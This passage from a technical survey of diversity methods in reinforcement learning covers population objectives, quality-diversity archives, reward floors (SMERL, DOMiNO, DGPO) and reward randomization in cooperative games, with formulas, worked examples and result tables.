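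A second version, built on the gradient-based algorithm TD3, trained five agents on Humanoid, where a simulated figure gets 5 points for every step it stays upright. Standing still for a whole episode therefore earns 5,000, and only a higher return shows that the figure has moved forward. After a million steps, the best agent's median return over seven seeds was 6,091, compared with 5,654 for five agents trained without the diversity term and 5,727 for a single agent. Both differences were statistically significant, but they compare only the best agents and do not measure how many ways of running the population found.

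On four tasks with one main solution, the evolution-strategies version did nearly as well as training for reward alone, and on a two-legged walker it did better. The novelty-search method failed to train on any of them. The choice of states for the action lists made little difference in two tasks, and most alternative kernels did about as well as the original.

### Trajectory diversity

Lupu, Hu and Foerster (2021), in *Trajectory Diversity for Zero-Shot Coordination*, use a population to prepare one agent for cooperation with strangers. They train $n$ policies together with an extra policy, the best response, which learns to play well with each of them. A more varied population gives it practice with more kinds of partner. The objective adds the returns of all these pairings, and of each policy with its own copy, to a weighted diversity score:

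$$\mathrm{JSD}_\gamma = -\frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbb{E}_{\tau\sim\pi_i}\Big[\frac{1}{T}\sum_t \log\frac{\bar\delta_t(\tau)}{\delta_{i,t}(\tau)}\Big], \qquad \delta_{i,t}(\tau) = \prod_{t'}\pi_i(a_{t'}\mid s_{t'})^{\gamma^{|t-t'|}}.$$

Here $\bar\delta_t$ is the average of $\delta_{i,t}$ over the policies, $T$ is the length of the episode, and $\gamma$ controls how far the comparison at time $t$ extends to earlier and later actions. The score is the Jensen–Shannon divergence between whole trajectories when $\gamma = 1$, and it compares the policies one action at a time when $\gamma = 0$. Lupu and colleagues introduced $\gamma$ because near-identical policies can otherwise reach the maximum score by differing in a single action of a long sequence.

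On the grid with $\gamma = 0$, the two staircases score 0.35 and a staircase and the edge route score 0.09, in proportion to how often their actions differ, instead of log 2 for both pairs. The score no longer saturates, but it ranks the pairs in the same wrong order as other action measures. For deterministic policies, any $\gamma$ above 0 brings back log 2, so intermediate values matter only for policies with some randomness.

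The first experiment used a game in which one player picks a row and the other a column of a ten-by-ten table. Most winning cells require the players to agree on one particular row and column. In the first column, though, both the top two rows give the full reward, so the partner's choice matters less. Best responses to diverse populations reliably found this solution and won with unfamiliar partners. Agents trained alone and best responses to ordinary populations did only slightly better than chance.

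In a longer paper with the same title, Lupu, Cui and colleagues (2021) tested the method on Hanabi, a cooperative card game with a maximum score of 25. Agents trained alone, with a method that already accounts for the game's symmetries, scored 23.65 in cross-play. A best response to a population of such agents scored 23.66, and adding trajectory diversity raised this to 24.09, so the improvement came from the population's variety rather than its size. Scores barely changed when agents played with copies of themselves.

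This score has known weaknesses. It equals the randomness of the whole population's trajectories minus the average randomness of each policy's own, as *Adaptive Coordination in Social Embodied Rearrangement* (2023) explains, so, like KL divergence and MMD, it favours predictable policies. *Diverse Conventions for Human-AI Collaboration* (2023) objects that it ignores the task reward. In the cooking game Overcooked, for example, it counts different walking routes as diversity even when the players divide the work in the same way. The method, known as TrajeDi, is still used. *Zero Shot Coordination for Sparse Reward Tasks with Diverse Reward Shapings* (2026) trains a separate TrajeDi population for each of several altered rewards and lets the best responses vote on every action.

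### Quality-diversity archives

An archive prevents clusters by giving each kind of behaviour its own place. The standard algorithm is MAP-Elites, which Mouret and Clune (2015), in *Illuminating search spaces by mapping elites*, describe in detail. The user divides the range of the behaviour descriptor into cells. For a two-legged robot, a cell might stand for gaits in which the left foot touches the ground 20 to 30 per cent of the time and the right foot 40 to 50 per cent. The algorithm then works as follows:

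1. It generates random policies, measures the return and descriptor of each, and puts them in their cells. If several land in one cell, the best stays.
2. It picks an occupied cell at random and makes a modified copy of the policy there.
3. It tests the copy and finds the cell that matches its behaviour.
4. If that cell is empty or holds a worse policy, the copy moves in. The algorithm then returns to step 2.

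Searching for policies for all the cells at once can work better than searching for each cell separately, because a slight change to a policy in one cell may produce a good policy for another. Some cells stay empty, either because no policy behaves that way or because the search never found one, and the archive does not show which.

Random changes work badly for large neural networks, which have too many parameters. PGA-MAP-Elites therefore produces half of the new policies by random variation and half by policy-gradient steps towards higher return. Flageat, Chalumeau and Cully (2022), in *Empirical analysis of PGA-MAP-Elites for Neuroevolution in Uncertain Domains*, found that the gradient steps were essential only early on, when they led the search to regions with good policies. They also describe a problem that affects archives in general. If the outcome of an episode depends partly on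 chance, a mediocre policy can score well by luck in its one test and keep a better one out of the cell. Repeated tests reduce this risk but slow the search down. QD-PG, a related method introduced in *Diversity Policy Gradient for Sample Efficient Quality-Diversity Optimization* (2020), also uses gradients to increase diversity. In each generation, half of the policies take a gradient step towards higher return and the other half take one towards new behaviour.

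*Proximal Policy Gradient Arborescence for Quality Diversity Reinforcement Learning* (Batra, Fontaine and colleagues, 2023) fills the archive from a single moving policy. Its algorithm, PPGA, uses PPO to estimate which changes to this policy would raise its return and which would raise the time each foot spends on the ground. It makes new policies by combining these changes in random proportions, then shifts the moving policy in the direction that improved the archive most. On Humanoid, PPGA's best policy had about four times the return of the best policies from earlier quality-diversity methods and matched ordinary PPO.

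*Phasic Diversity Optimization for Population-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Jiang, Piao and colleagues, 2024) combines an archive with DvD's determinant. Jiang and colleagues doubt that Thompson sampling can find a good weight for diversity, because the effect of each weight changes as the agents learn, and a bad choice can do damage that lasts after the algorithm abandons it. Their method therefore has two phases. In the first, the agents train for return alone. In the second, the algorithm copies good agents from the archive and increases the copies' determinant without regard to return. A copy that gets worse cannot replace a better agent. Some agents may start as exact copies of each other, which would make the determinant zero, so the method replaces $K$ with $\beta K + (1-\beta)I$, where $I$ is the identity matrix and $\beta$ is less than 1.

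In a simulated dogfight with five agents and an archive of 100 cells, this method filled 50.8 cells on average and its best agent scored 972. DvD filled 33.0 cells with a best score of 575, and a population without a diversity term filled 20.2 with a best score of 968. At least in this task, mixing diversity into the main objective hurt the best agent, and separating the phases avoided that loss. But more rounds of diversity training lowered the score of the worst agent in the archive.

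### Repulsive Population Policy Optimization

Archives become expensive as the descriptor grows. Fifty intervals per dimension make 2,500 cells in two dimensions and 6.25 million in four. Hedayatian and Nikolaidis (2025), in *Soft Quality-Diversity Optimization*, do without cells by treating each policy as a lamp in the space of descriptors. Better policies shine more brightly, and the light fades with distance. A population is good if it lights up the whole space. The exact amount of light is hard to compute, but for policies with qualities $f_i$ and descriptors $b_i$ they derive a lower bound that, up to a constant factor, is

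$$S = \sum_i f_i - \sum_{i<j}\sqrt{f_i f_j}\,\exp\Big(-\frac{\|b_i-b_j\|^2}{\ell^2}\Big).$$

The first sum rewards quality. The second penalises pairs of policies that behave alike, more heavily when both are good. A weak policy can therefore improve first and move away from the others later.

Because the penalty fades with distance, this score can avoid the clusters that average distance encourages, but only if $\ell$ is small enough. In the earlier example of four policies on a line, if each has a quality of 1 and $\ell = 0.3$, even spacing scores 3.1 and two pairs of duplicates score 2.0. If $\ell = 0.5$, even spacing scores 1.7 and the duplicates score 1.9.

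Repulsive Population Policy Optimization (RePPO), which Hedayatian and colleagues published in October 2026, applies this objective to reinforcement learning. It requires a descriptor that adds up signals $m(s,a)$ from individual steps, such as whether a foot is touching the ground. The gradient of $S$ for policy $k$ is then an ordinary policy gradient with a modified reward:

$$\tilde r_k(s,a) = W_k\, r(s,a) + c_k \cdot m(s,a), \qquad c_k = \sum_{i\neq k}\frac{2\sqrt{f_k f_i}}{\ell^2}\, e^{-\|b_k-b_i\|^2/\ell^2}\,(b_k-b_i).$$

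The vector $c_k$ points away from similar policies. For example, suppose two policies each have a quality of 1, their foot-contact values are 0.4 and 0.6, and $\ell^2 = 0.1$. Then $c_1 = -2.7$ and $c_2 = 2.7$, so touching the ground lowers the first policy's reward and raises the second's. The repulsion is strongest at a distance of $\ell/\sqrt{2}$, here 0.22. It is zero between exact copies, so they start to separate only once chance differences appear.

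RePPO departs from this formula to keep training stable. It fixes the task weight $W_k$ at 1, because the exact value can become negative, which would reward a policy for doing worse. It also smooths the estimates of quality and behaviour over time, limits the size of the diversity term, and usually counts only the eight nearest policies. It recalculates the diversity weights after each batch of episodes, then holds them fixed while PPO updates the policies.

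The main experiments trained 32 policies on four simulated robots, using 2.05 billion steps per population. The comparison excluded policies that earned less than 10 per cent of the best known return, or less than 25 per cent on Ant, where near-motionless policies could reach 10 per cent. The table gives the mean return of the remaining policies and, after the slash, their Vendi Score, or effective number of behaviours. DCRL-ME, a later method in the MAP-Elites family, was the strongest archive method overall.

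| Robot | RePPO | DCRL-ME | Independent PPO runs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant | 3,011 / 1.82 | 1,174 / 2.69 | 3,683 / 1.10 |
| HalfCheetah | 4,419 / 6.02 | 4,471 / 5.55 | 9,125 / 1.04 |
| Humanoid | 6,130 / 6.38 | 4,263 / 3.27 | 6,744 / 1.28 |
| Walker2D | 4,035 / 4.59 | 3,214 / 5.21 | 6,191 / 1.15 |

Independent runs again produced 32 policies that behaved in nearly the same way. Hedayatian and colleagues compare methods by multiplying mean return by Vendi Score, and RePPO had the highest product on all four robots. By this measure, twice as many distinct behaviours make up for half the mean return. On HalfCheetah, RePPO's policies earned less than half as much on average as those from independent runs, so someone who needs every policy to perform well might prefer a different trade-off. The best policy in each RePPO population came within 7 per cent of the best from independent runs or exceeded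 it. PPGA found the best single Humanoid policy, with a return of 9,907 compared with RePPO's 8,190, though it used a third more steps.

In further tests on Humanoid, very large values of $\ell$ pushed the policies into the corners of the descriptor space and left the centre empty, much as duplicates gathered at the two ends of the line.

RePPO also trained populations of eight on four Atari games, where the policies see only the screen. It was more diverse than independent training in every game, and its mean scores were similar or higher:

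| Game | RePPO | Independent PPO runs |
|---|---|---|
| Boxing | 91 / 2.96 | 93 / 1.72 |
| Asterix | 2,939 / 4.01 | 2,945 / 2.46 |
| Seaquest | 1,855 / 4.33 | 1,469 / 1.50 |
| Ms. Pac-Man | 2,088 / 3.38 | 2,215 / 2.30 |

An archive method adapted to large networks scored far lower in all four games, although it was slightly more diverse in Ms. Pac-Man.

In Seaquest, where the player steers a submarine, every independently trained policy patrolled near the sea floor. Some of RePPO's policies stayed higher up, and in four of the five seeds the best of them operated just below the surface and outscored every independent policy. This is good evidence that spreading a population out can uncover a better strategy. However, the researchers had chosen depth as one of the two descriptor dimensions, so the search was already set up to find policies that differed in depth, which turned out to matter.

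### Cost and population size

If each policy needs the same amount of experience, training ten together takes as much experience as training them one after another, but less time. Coordination uses up some of the time saved. Jiang and colleagues point out that a joint diversity loss makes the separate training processes exchange gradients and wait for one another. All the policies also have to stay in memory while they train. DvD reduces the experience needed by letting every agent learn from a shared store. Its five Humanoid agents used a million steps in total, but training still took longer than for a single agent.

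Members of a population also have to adjust to one another throughout training, which may be why joint training found fewer landmarks than sequential training in the navigation test by Fu and colleagues. Their test is the closest thing to a direct comparison of the two methods, but it covers only one simple task.

The user of a population method also has to guess how many solutions there are. If a task has only two optimal policies, a population of three optimal agents must contain a duplicate, so DvD's determinant is 0 whether the population covers both solutions or repeats one three times. In practice the copies are never exact, and a population of three did learn both directions on Cheetah, but a population of five did worse.

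The determinant also shrinks as the population grows. If every pair of policies has a similarity of 0.5, the determinant is 0.5 for three policies, 0.19 for five and 0.01 for ten, so the same $\lambda$ has much less influence in a large population. Parker-Holder and colleagues suggest that an algorithm might learn the right population size during training, but DvD does not.

With RePPO, extra members do less harm but bring diminishing returns. Hedayatian and colleagues varied the population size on Humanoid while keeping the total number of steps fixed:

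| Policies | Steps per policy | Vendi Score | Mean return |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 | 256 million | 3.76 | 5,272 |
| 16 | 128 million | 5.21 | 6,182 |
| 32 | 64 million | 6.33 | 6,200 |
| 64 | 32 million | 6.97 | 5,522 |

Going from 32 to 64 policies raised the number of effective behaviours by about 0.6 and lowered the mean return by 11 per cent. The low return with eight policies is harder to explain, since each policy had the most training, but it is based on three seeds whose results varied widely.

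## Keeping every policy close to the best reward

The methods so far maximise return and treat difference as a requirement or a bonus. Another group makes return the requirement and maximises difference:

$$\max_{\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M} \mathrm{Div}(\pi_1,\dots,\pi_M) \quad \text{subject to } J(\pi_i) \ge \alpha J^* \ \text{ for every } i.$$

Every policy must achieve a return of at least $\alpha J^*$, where $J^*$ is the best achievable return and $\alpha$ is a fraction, often set to 0.9.

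Lowering $\alpha$ admits more policies. On the five-by-five grid with $\gamma = 0.9$, each pair of extra moves multiplies the return by 0.81. Counting only routes that never enter a cell twice, the floor admits the following:

| $\alpha$ | Longest route allowed | Number of routes |
|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 8 moves | 70 |
| 0.8 | 10 moves | 294 |
| 0.65 | 12 moves | 804 |
| 0.5 | 14 moves | 1,760 |

The floor applies to a policy's average return, not to each episode. With $\alpha = 0.9$, a policy that takes a shortest route in nine episodes out of ten and fails to arrive in the tenth is admissible.

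### SMERL: a bonus only for good episodes

Kumar and colleagues represent all the policies with one network. It takes the state and a code $z$ as input, so $\pi(a \mid s, z)$ is a different policy for each code. Their algorithm, SMERL, draws a random code at the start of each episode and keeps it until the end. A second network $q$, the discriminator, learns to predict the code from the states the agent visits.

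The algorithm needs an estimate of $J^*$, so the researchers first train an ordinary agent with SAC and use its return. SMERL then pays a diversity bonus only in episodes whose return $R(\tau)$ comes within $\varepsilon$ of that estimate:

$$r_t^{\text{SMERL}} = r_t + w\,\mathbb{1}\big[R(\tau) \ge J^* - \varepsilon\big]\,\big(\log q(z \mid s_{t+1}) - \log p(z)\big).$$

The indicator $\mathbb{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the condition holds and 0 otherwise, $w$ is the weight of the bonus, and $p(z)$ is the probability of drawing the code. With five equally likely codes, the bonus before weighting is $\log 5$, about 1.61, for a state where the discriminator is certain of the correct code, and 0 for a state where it can only guess at random. If $J^* = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 10$, an episode with a return of 92 receives the bonus and one with a return of 88 receives only its task reward.

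Kumar and colleagues prove that every deterministic policy within $\varepsilon$ of the best return is the best policy for some altered version of the task. A set containing all these policies would therefore include a best policy for each of those altered tasks. But the proof requires at least as many codes as there are near-optimal policies. On the grid, that means at least 70 codes even with $\alpha = 0.9$, while the main experiments used five.

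In these experiments, the researchers trained three simulated robots in unchanged surroundings, then altered the task by putting an obstacle in the robot's path, pushing one of its joints for a few steps, or switching off some of its motors for up to 100 steps. They tried each of the five policies once on the altered task and used the one with the highest return for the final test. Averaged over three seeds, SMERL was at least as robust as SAC with one policy or with five. With the largest alterations, most robots failed whatever the method.

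The comparison has two weaknesses. Kumar and colleagues chose $w$ and $\varepsilon$ by testing on one of the obstacle courses, so that test was not entirely new to SMERL. Simply adding the diversity reward to the task reward did better than SMERL when the two-legged walker's motors failed.

The returns of the individual policies show where the benefit comes from. In the task below, a simulated cheetah must reach a nearby point. Its return is minus its total distance from that point, so values closer to zero are better. The figures come from a single seed.

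| Force on the joint | Policy 1 | Policy 2 | Policy 3 | Policy 4 | Policy 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | −86 | −87 | −133 | −77 | −72 |
| 300 | −223 | −357 | −398 | −1,239 | −424 |
| 500 | −869 | −528 | −284 | −1,196 | −670 |
| 900 | −1,249 | −1,238 | −1,425 | −1,264 | −1,283 |

Policy 5 was the best without a push but only fourth at a force of 300. Policy 3 was the worst without a push but by far the best at 500. Results were similar for a one-legged hopper. At a force of 90, its originally best policy fell from 664 to 191, while another stayed at about 630. With obstacles in the cheetah's path, however, policy 5 was the best at every obstacle height, so the other four did not help.

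The table also shows that SMERL encourages near-optimal returns but does not guarantee them. Only policy 4 came within 10 per cent of policy 5's return on the original task. A strict minimum at that level would have excluded policy 3, which was the most useful at a force of 500.

### Successor features with an adjustable weight

Zahavy and colleagues (2021) enforce the floor with a constrained Markov decision process, a reinforcement learning problem with a limit on a second reward. Their method adds one policy at a time. The first policy trains on the task alone, and its average reward is the estimate of $J^*$. Each later policy maximises a reward for having different successor features from the earlier ones, while earning at least 90 per cent of that estimate on the task.

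A fixed weight on the diversity reward cannot reliably solve this problem. Suppose behaviour A earns a task reward of 1 and a diversity reward of 0, behaviour B earns 0.5 and 1, and the agent can choose between them at random at the start of each episode. With a floor of 0.9 on the average task reward, the best policy chooses A 80 per cent of the time, which gives an average task reward of 0.9 and an average diversity reward of 0.2. But an agent that maximises the task reward plus $c$ times the diversity reward always chooses A if $c$ is below 0.5 and B if $c$ is above 0.5. At exactly 0.5, every mixture scores the same, so the agent may not learn the 80 per cent mixture.

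Zahavy and colleagues therefore adjust the weight during training. The agent receives

$$r = \sigma(\lambda)\, r_{\text{task}} + \big(1 - \sigma(\lambda)\big)\, r_{\text{div}},$$

where the sigmoid function $\sigma$ turns the multiplier $\lambda$ into a number between 0 and 1. The algorithm keeps a running average of the task reward from recent episodes. If this average is below the floor, $\lambda$ rises and the task counts for more. If it is above the floor, $\lambda$ falls and diversity counts for more. An extra term keeps $\sigma(\lambda)$ away from 0 and 1, where it would respond very slowly to changes in $\lambda$.

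In tests with a two-legged walker, all but one of the policies met the 90 per cent floor. A simulated dog trained repeatedly on the task alone always stood on four legs, but with the diversity reward it learned several ways of standing on three. Zahavy and colleagues judged the variety only by eye. When they based the diversity reward on a discriminator like SMERL's instead, the behaviour was less varied. They suspect that ordinary policies are already easy enough to tell apart, so this reward does little to push them further apart.

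### DOMiNO: one multiplier for each policy

DOMiNO, which Zahavy and colleagues published the following year, trains all the policies together in one network with a code for each. It pushes each policy's successor features $\psi^i$ away from those of its nearest neighbour. The diversity objective and the reward derived from it are

$$\mathrm{Div} = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_i \min_{j \ne i} \|\psi^i - \psi^j\|^2, \qquad r_{\text{div}}^i(s,a) = \phi(s,a) \cdot \big(\psi^i - \psi^{j^*}\big),$$

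where $j^*$ is the policy closest to policy $i$. As an invented example, let the two features record whether the left and the right foot are on the ground. If policy 2 averages $(0.7, 0.5)$ and its nearest neighbour $(0.5, 0.6)$, the difference is $(0.2, -0.1)$. Policy 2 then earns 0.2 for every step with its left foot down and loses 0.1 for every step with its right foot down, which exaggerates the difference that already exists.

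The first policy receives only the task reward, and its current average reward sets the floor for the others, so the floor rises as the first policy learns. Each of the other policies has its own multiplier, which balances the two rewards as in the 2021 method. One policy can therefore be trained mainly on the task while another, already above the floor, moves further from the rest.

A second version multiplies the diversity reward by $1 - (\ell_i/\ell_0)^3$, where $\ell_i$ is the distance to the nearest policy and $\ell_0$ is a target chosen by the user. The factor is 7/8 at half the target distance, zero at the target, and −7 at twice the target, where it pulls the policies back together. The user can set both the minimum return and the desired distance between policies. On a task where the walker has to stand, the returns and distances followed these two settings closely.

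Lowering $\alpha$ usually increased diversity, but not always on the walker's walking task. Zahavy and colleagues suggest that walking badly may be less stable than walking well, so there are fewer distinct ways to do it. They also point out that the multipliers tend to push each policy down to the floor. Diversity then depends on the number of policies close to the floor, which need not grow as $\alpha$ falls. On the grid, for instance, 2,224 routes take exactly 18 moves, but only 104 take exactly 24.

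To test robustness, DOMiNO was used to train ten policies with $\alpha = 0.9$. The walker's body or motion was then changed, or two of its joints were repeatedly disabled. Each policy ran for ten episodes in the changed environment, and the best then ran for 40 more. Over 20 training seeds, DOMiNO matched an ordinary single policy when the changes were small and got 1.5 to 2 times the reward when they were large. Ten policies trained without a diversity reward did no better than one, so the benefit came from variety rather than from having ten chances. DOMiNO's returns still fell as the changes grew, but more slowly than the single policy's.

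A different two-legged robot trained on flat ground with $\alpha = 0.7$. When the researchers resized parts of its legs by up to 35 per cent, DOMiNO's returns fell less than those of ordinary agents. Its returns also fell less on ground with stumps or pits, although the drop was still large. On stairs, it did about as well as ordinary agents.

A SMERL-style method that used DOMiNO's diversity reward and a well-chosen bonus weight was about as robust as DOMiNO, so these tests do not show that separate multipliers beat SMERL's switch. DOMiNO does avoid the need to tune that weight, which was difficult. A weight of 0.5 seemed best from the results on the original task, but 1 worked better after the changes. A weight tuned for ten policies also produced no diversity in sets of any other size.

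*Discovering Creative Behaviors through DUPLEX* (León, Riccio and colleagues, 2024) extends this approach to the racing game Gran Turismo 7 and to robots that perform several tasks. León and colleagues want each policy to adapt to the situation while still differing from the others in it, partly because varied opponents make a game more engaging. Estimates of average features and returns become less reliable in fast-changing environments. The researchers therefore average the predictions of several networks that estimate future rewards, and scale the diversity reward with the policies' total task return so that diversity has little influence while the policies are still poor.

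### Reaching a distant solution

A floor can also keep a search near the first good solution. Suppose SMERL's policies all learn to reach the same landmark. To find another, a policy must first try routes that reach neither landmark, and those episodes earn no bonus because their reward is below the floor. The bonus therefore encourages new routes to the first landmark more than a search for the second.

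Chen, Huang and colleagues (2022), in *DGPO*, observed this in a task with four equally good landmarks, where SMERL found only one. Their own algorithm separates the policies before it applies the floor. DGPO also uses one network with a code, but its diversity reward compares each policy with its most similar rival:

$$r_t^{\text{in}} = \min_{z' \ne z} \log \frac{q(z \mid s_{t+1})}{q(z \mid s_{t+1}) + q(z' \mid s_{t+1})}.$$

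The reward is $\log 0.5$ when the discriminator cannot tell two policies apart and approaches 0 as the probability it assigns to the correct policy approaches 1. A threshold of $\log 0.9$ roughly means that this probability must be at least nine times the probability of the most likely other policy.

DGPO works on two constrained problems. The first maximises return subject to a minimum diversity, and the second maximises diversity subject to a minimum return. In practice, two switches combine them into one reward:

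| | Return below target | Return at or above target |
|---|---|---|
| Diversity below threshold | $r^{\text{in}}$ | $2r^{\text{in}}$ |
| Diversity at or above threshold | $r$ | $r + r^{\text{in}}$ |

The policies first move apart, then learn the task, and then spread out further. Chen and colleagues set the return target at 0.9 times the return of an ordinary run. If returns are negative, they use 1.1, because multiplying a negative return by 0.9 would set the target above what the ordinary run achieved.

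DGPO found all four landmarks, and both solutions to a harder task in which three agents have to cover three landmarks. RSPO also found them all, but needed about 1.7 times as much training as DGPO in the first task and 15 times as much in the second. When the researchers removed the first constrained problem, which requires diversity early on, DGPO found only one solution to the harder task.

Robot manipulation poses a similar problem, since a robot arm may have to try a very different movement before it finds another way to do the job. Standard exploration methods can raise the return without making the policies more diverse. One alternative is to first use an evolutionary algorithm to find varied, complete movement sequences that earn a high reward, then use them as starting points for policy training.

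### Should poor solutions count?

Zhou et al. (RSPO) and Fu et al. (SIPO) object that a reward floor excludes genuine solutions with lower payoffs. In the stag hunt, hunting hares earns a quarter of the best return, so any $\alpha$ above 0.25 rules out that equilibrium. In the hard four-landmark task, rewards range from 1 to 1.3, and an $\alpha$ of 0.9 leaves only the best two landmarks.

Lowering $\alpha$ far enough to admit these solutions also admits failures. With $\alpha = 0.25$ in the stag hunt, a pair of players who hunt stags but often fail can earn as much as a pair who hunt hares. The hare hunters have no reason to change, while the stag hunters could earn more by hunting better. A floor cannot distinguish between the two pairs because it depends only on the return.

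The floor also depends on which landmark the first policy finds. If it finds the landmark worth 1, the floor is 0.9 and all four landmarks qualify, but if it finds the one worth 1.3, the same $\alpha$ excludes two of them. Zahavy and colleagues also tried basing DOMiNO's floor on the best policy in the set and got similar results on their walking robot. In the landmark task, however, finding a better landmark would then raise the floor and could force other policies to leave theirs.

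The argument for requiring a minimum reward is that many of the policies found without one perform badly. When Kumar and colleagues trained policies for diversity alone, they only occasionally solved the task. Even RSPO's fifth hopper policy received less than half the reward of its first.

But requiring a minimum return does not produce fully trained policies either. DOMiNO's policies tend to end up just above the minimum because the algorithm gives up any surplus return for more diversity. Many would probably get higher returns if they trained on the task alone. An RSPO policy that has moved clear of the novelty threshold has already trained on the task alone.

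Whether to set a reward floor depends on what the policies are for. If a robot needs a backup gait in case a motor fails, each policy must work reasonably well, so a floor makes sense. The same applies to a racing game that needs varied but competitive opponents. In a multi-player game where the aim is to map the equilibria, a floor would exclude some of them.

A floor based on the best possible return can also be misleading when predicting what ordinary training might produce. Training in the stag hunt usually produces policies that hunt hare, so a high floor would exclude the most likely outcome. But in CoinRun, going right and getting the coin earn the same reward during training, so even an $\alpha$ close to 1 would admit both policies.

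## Varying the reward function to reach other solutions

Changing the task's own reward can also lead to different solutions. Tang and colleagues developed this approach for games in which ordinary training rarely reaches the best solution.

### Why both players settle for the hare

The stag hunt is the simplest of these games. Each cell gives the row player's payoff first:

| | Partner hunts stag | Partner hunts hare |
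|---|---|---|
| Hunt stag | 4, 4 | $c$, 3 |
| Hunt hare | 3, $c$ | 1, 1 |

Both matching choices are Nash equilibria, since neither player gains by switching alone. In self-play, the learning algorithm controls both players, and each player follows the gradient of its own return. If the partner hunts the stag with probability $p$, the gradient of a player's average payoff with respect to its own probability of hunting the stag is

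$$p\,(4 - 3) - (1 - p)(1 - c).$$

Hunting the stag instead of the hare gains 1 point if the partner also hunts the stag and loses $1 - c$ points otherwise. With $c = -100$ and $p = 0.9$, the gradient is $0.9 - 10.1 = -9.2$. If both players start at $p = 0.9$, each becomes less likely to hunt the stag, which makes the other's gradient more negative, and they end up hunting hares.

### Reward randomization

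Tang and colleagues write the reward as a weighted sum of a few features, $r = \sum_k w_k \phi_k$, where each feature $\phi_k$ usually records an event, such as eating an apple. Their algorithm, reward-randomized policy gradient (RPG), keeps the features and changes the weights:

1. It draws several sets of weights at random from a fixed range.
2. It trains a separate pair of policies on each altered reward.
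3. It lets each pair play the original game and selects the pair with the highest return.
4. It fine-tunes that pair, meaning that it continues their training on the original reward.

The algorithm includes fine-tuning because an equilibrium of the altered game may not be an equilibrium of the original game. Before fine-tuning, it retrains the network that estimates future reward, because that network's estimates are still based on the altered game.

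The stag hunt has one weight for each of its four payoffs. By Theorem 2 in the paper, $N$ altered games produce a pair of stag hunters with probability at least $1 - 0.6^N$ if the four weights are drawn uniformly between −1 and 1 and the starting probabilities uniformly between 0 and 1. For ten games, the probability is at least 99.4 per cent. Ten restarts in the original game with $c = -100$ would succeed at most 18 per cent of the time.

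The constant 0.6 is slightly too low. The proof counts a game as a success whenever both players start by moving towards the stag, but in some random games one of them later turns back. In half of the random games, a player does best to hunt the stag if their partner does. In half of those, the stag is also the better choice when the partner hunts the hare, so training always finds it. The other half of those games have both equilibria, and by symmetry training reaches the stag in half of them. The chance of success per game is therefore $1/4 + 1/8 = 3/8$, and at least one of ten games succeeds 99.1 per cent of the time. The advantage over restarts remains, because the chance per game does not depend on how large the loss is in the original game.

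Tang and colleagues also tested a version with ten rounds and $c = -50$, in which the two players can earn at most 80 combined. Training on the original reward produced a combined score of 20, the total for hunting hares in every round. Rewarding only joint stag hunting produced 74.8 in the original game, without fine-tuning. Rewarding the players only for making different choices produced −470, so randomizing the reward is useful mainly when the resulting policies are then checked in the original game.

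### Monster-Hunt and Escalation

Monster-Hunt takes place on a five-by-five grid with two players, two apples and a monster that always moves towards the nearer player. If both players meet the monster together, each gets 5 points. A player who meets it alone loses 2, and an apple is worth 2. The safe equilibrium is to eat apples, and the best one is to meet and then chase the monster together. There are also many equilibria in which both players stand in the same place and wait for the monster.

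With weights of 0 for a joint catch, 5 for an apple and 0 for meeting the monster alone, players avoided the monster and ate only apples. With weights of 5, 0 and 2 in the same order, some runs learned to chase the monster and others to wait in a corner. After fine-tuning, RPG reached the best equilibrium in all three runs. Its returns were higher than those of six other methods, including a population of ordinary runs, several exploration methods, and training both players on their combined reward.

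Zhou and colleagues later compared the strategies that several methods found over 20 rounds:

| Method | Apples | Corner | Edge | Chase |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RSPO | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| RPG | yes | yes | no | yes |
| MAVEN, a multi-agent exploration method | yes | yes | no | no |
| Restarts | yes | no | no | no |
| Masood and Doshi-Velez | yes | no | no | no |
| Bonus for unfamiliar states | yes | no | no | no |

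RSPO filters out trajectories that resemble earlier policies. It found the chase only with its extra reward for surprising payoffs, and without that reward it kept finding new places to wait. When Zhou and colleagues removed all the extra rewards, few trajectories passed the filter in the round after the apple strategy.

In Escalation, the game with the moving light, each joint step earns both players 1 point. If only one player follows the light, that player loses $0.9L$ points, where $L$ is the number of joint steps so far, so after ten joint steps the loss is 9 points. In each equilibrium, the players stop together after a certain number of steps.

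When Tang and colleagues set the penalty to zero, their players learned the best equilibrium, which is never to stop. RSPO found it in its second round with the penalty in place. Restarts, Masood and Doshi-Velez's method and the bonus for unfamiliar states found no cooperative equilibrium. Even without smoothed rewards, RSPO found about as many equilibria over ten rounds as RPG. SMERL adds its diversity bonus only after a policy achieves a high return. It never reached such a return in either game, and all its policies followed the same uncooperative strategy.

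RSPO's results are more impressive than those of reward randomization because it used less information. To randomize a reward, the user must know which events earn points and be able to change each value separately. RSPO needs only the total reward at each step. In CoinRun the only rewarded event is reaching the coin, and multiplying its value by a positive number leaves the best policies unchanged. Randomization could produce a policy that goes right regardless of the coin only if the designer had already thought to add a feature for going right.

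### What fine-tuning changes

A policy from an altered game was first trained towards a different objective, and fine-tuning may or may not remove the effects. In one experiment it clearly changed the policy's behaviour. Agar.io is an online game in which players control cells that grow by eating smaller ones. Tang and colleagues used a version with two learning players and five scripted ones, and varied both the reward for eating the other learner and how far the two learners shared their rewards. In one setting, players gained points for mass they ate but lost none for mass they gave up:

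| Training | Reward | Times a player ate the other learner's cells |
|---|---|---|
| Best of several ordinary runs | 3.3 | 0.4 |
| Best altered reward | 6.0 | 0.5 |
| The same policies after fine-tuning | 8.9 | 0.9 |

The best altered reward gave nothing for eating the other learner. During fine-tuning, the players learned to eat each other more often, taking turns to split their cells and feed part of themselves to the other. Since there was no penalty for losing mass, they could earn points by passing the same mass back and forth. The gains were much smaller in the standard setting, where losing mass was penalized. There, the best altered reward only matched the best ordinary run at 3.8, and fine-tuning raised this to 4.3.

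Fine-tuning can correct a policy only in situations that occur during fine-tuning. Suppose two Monster-Hunt players first learn with a bonus for meeting the monster alone. If they always move together by the time fine-tuning starts, they never experience the penalty for meeting it alone, and either player might still approach the monster when its partner is absent. Similarly, the Escalation players trained without a penalty learned that being left alone does not reduce their reward. Tang and colleagues did not fine-tune them because they earn the maximum with each other. That score does not show how they would act with a partner who stops early.

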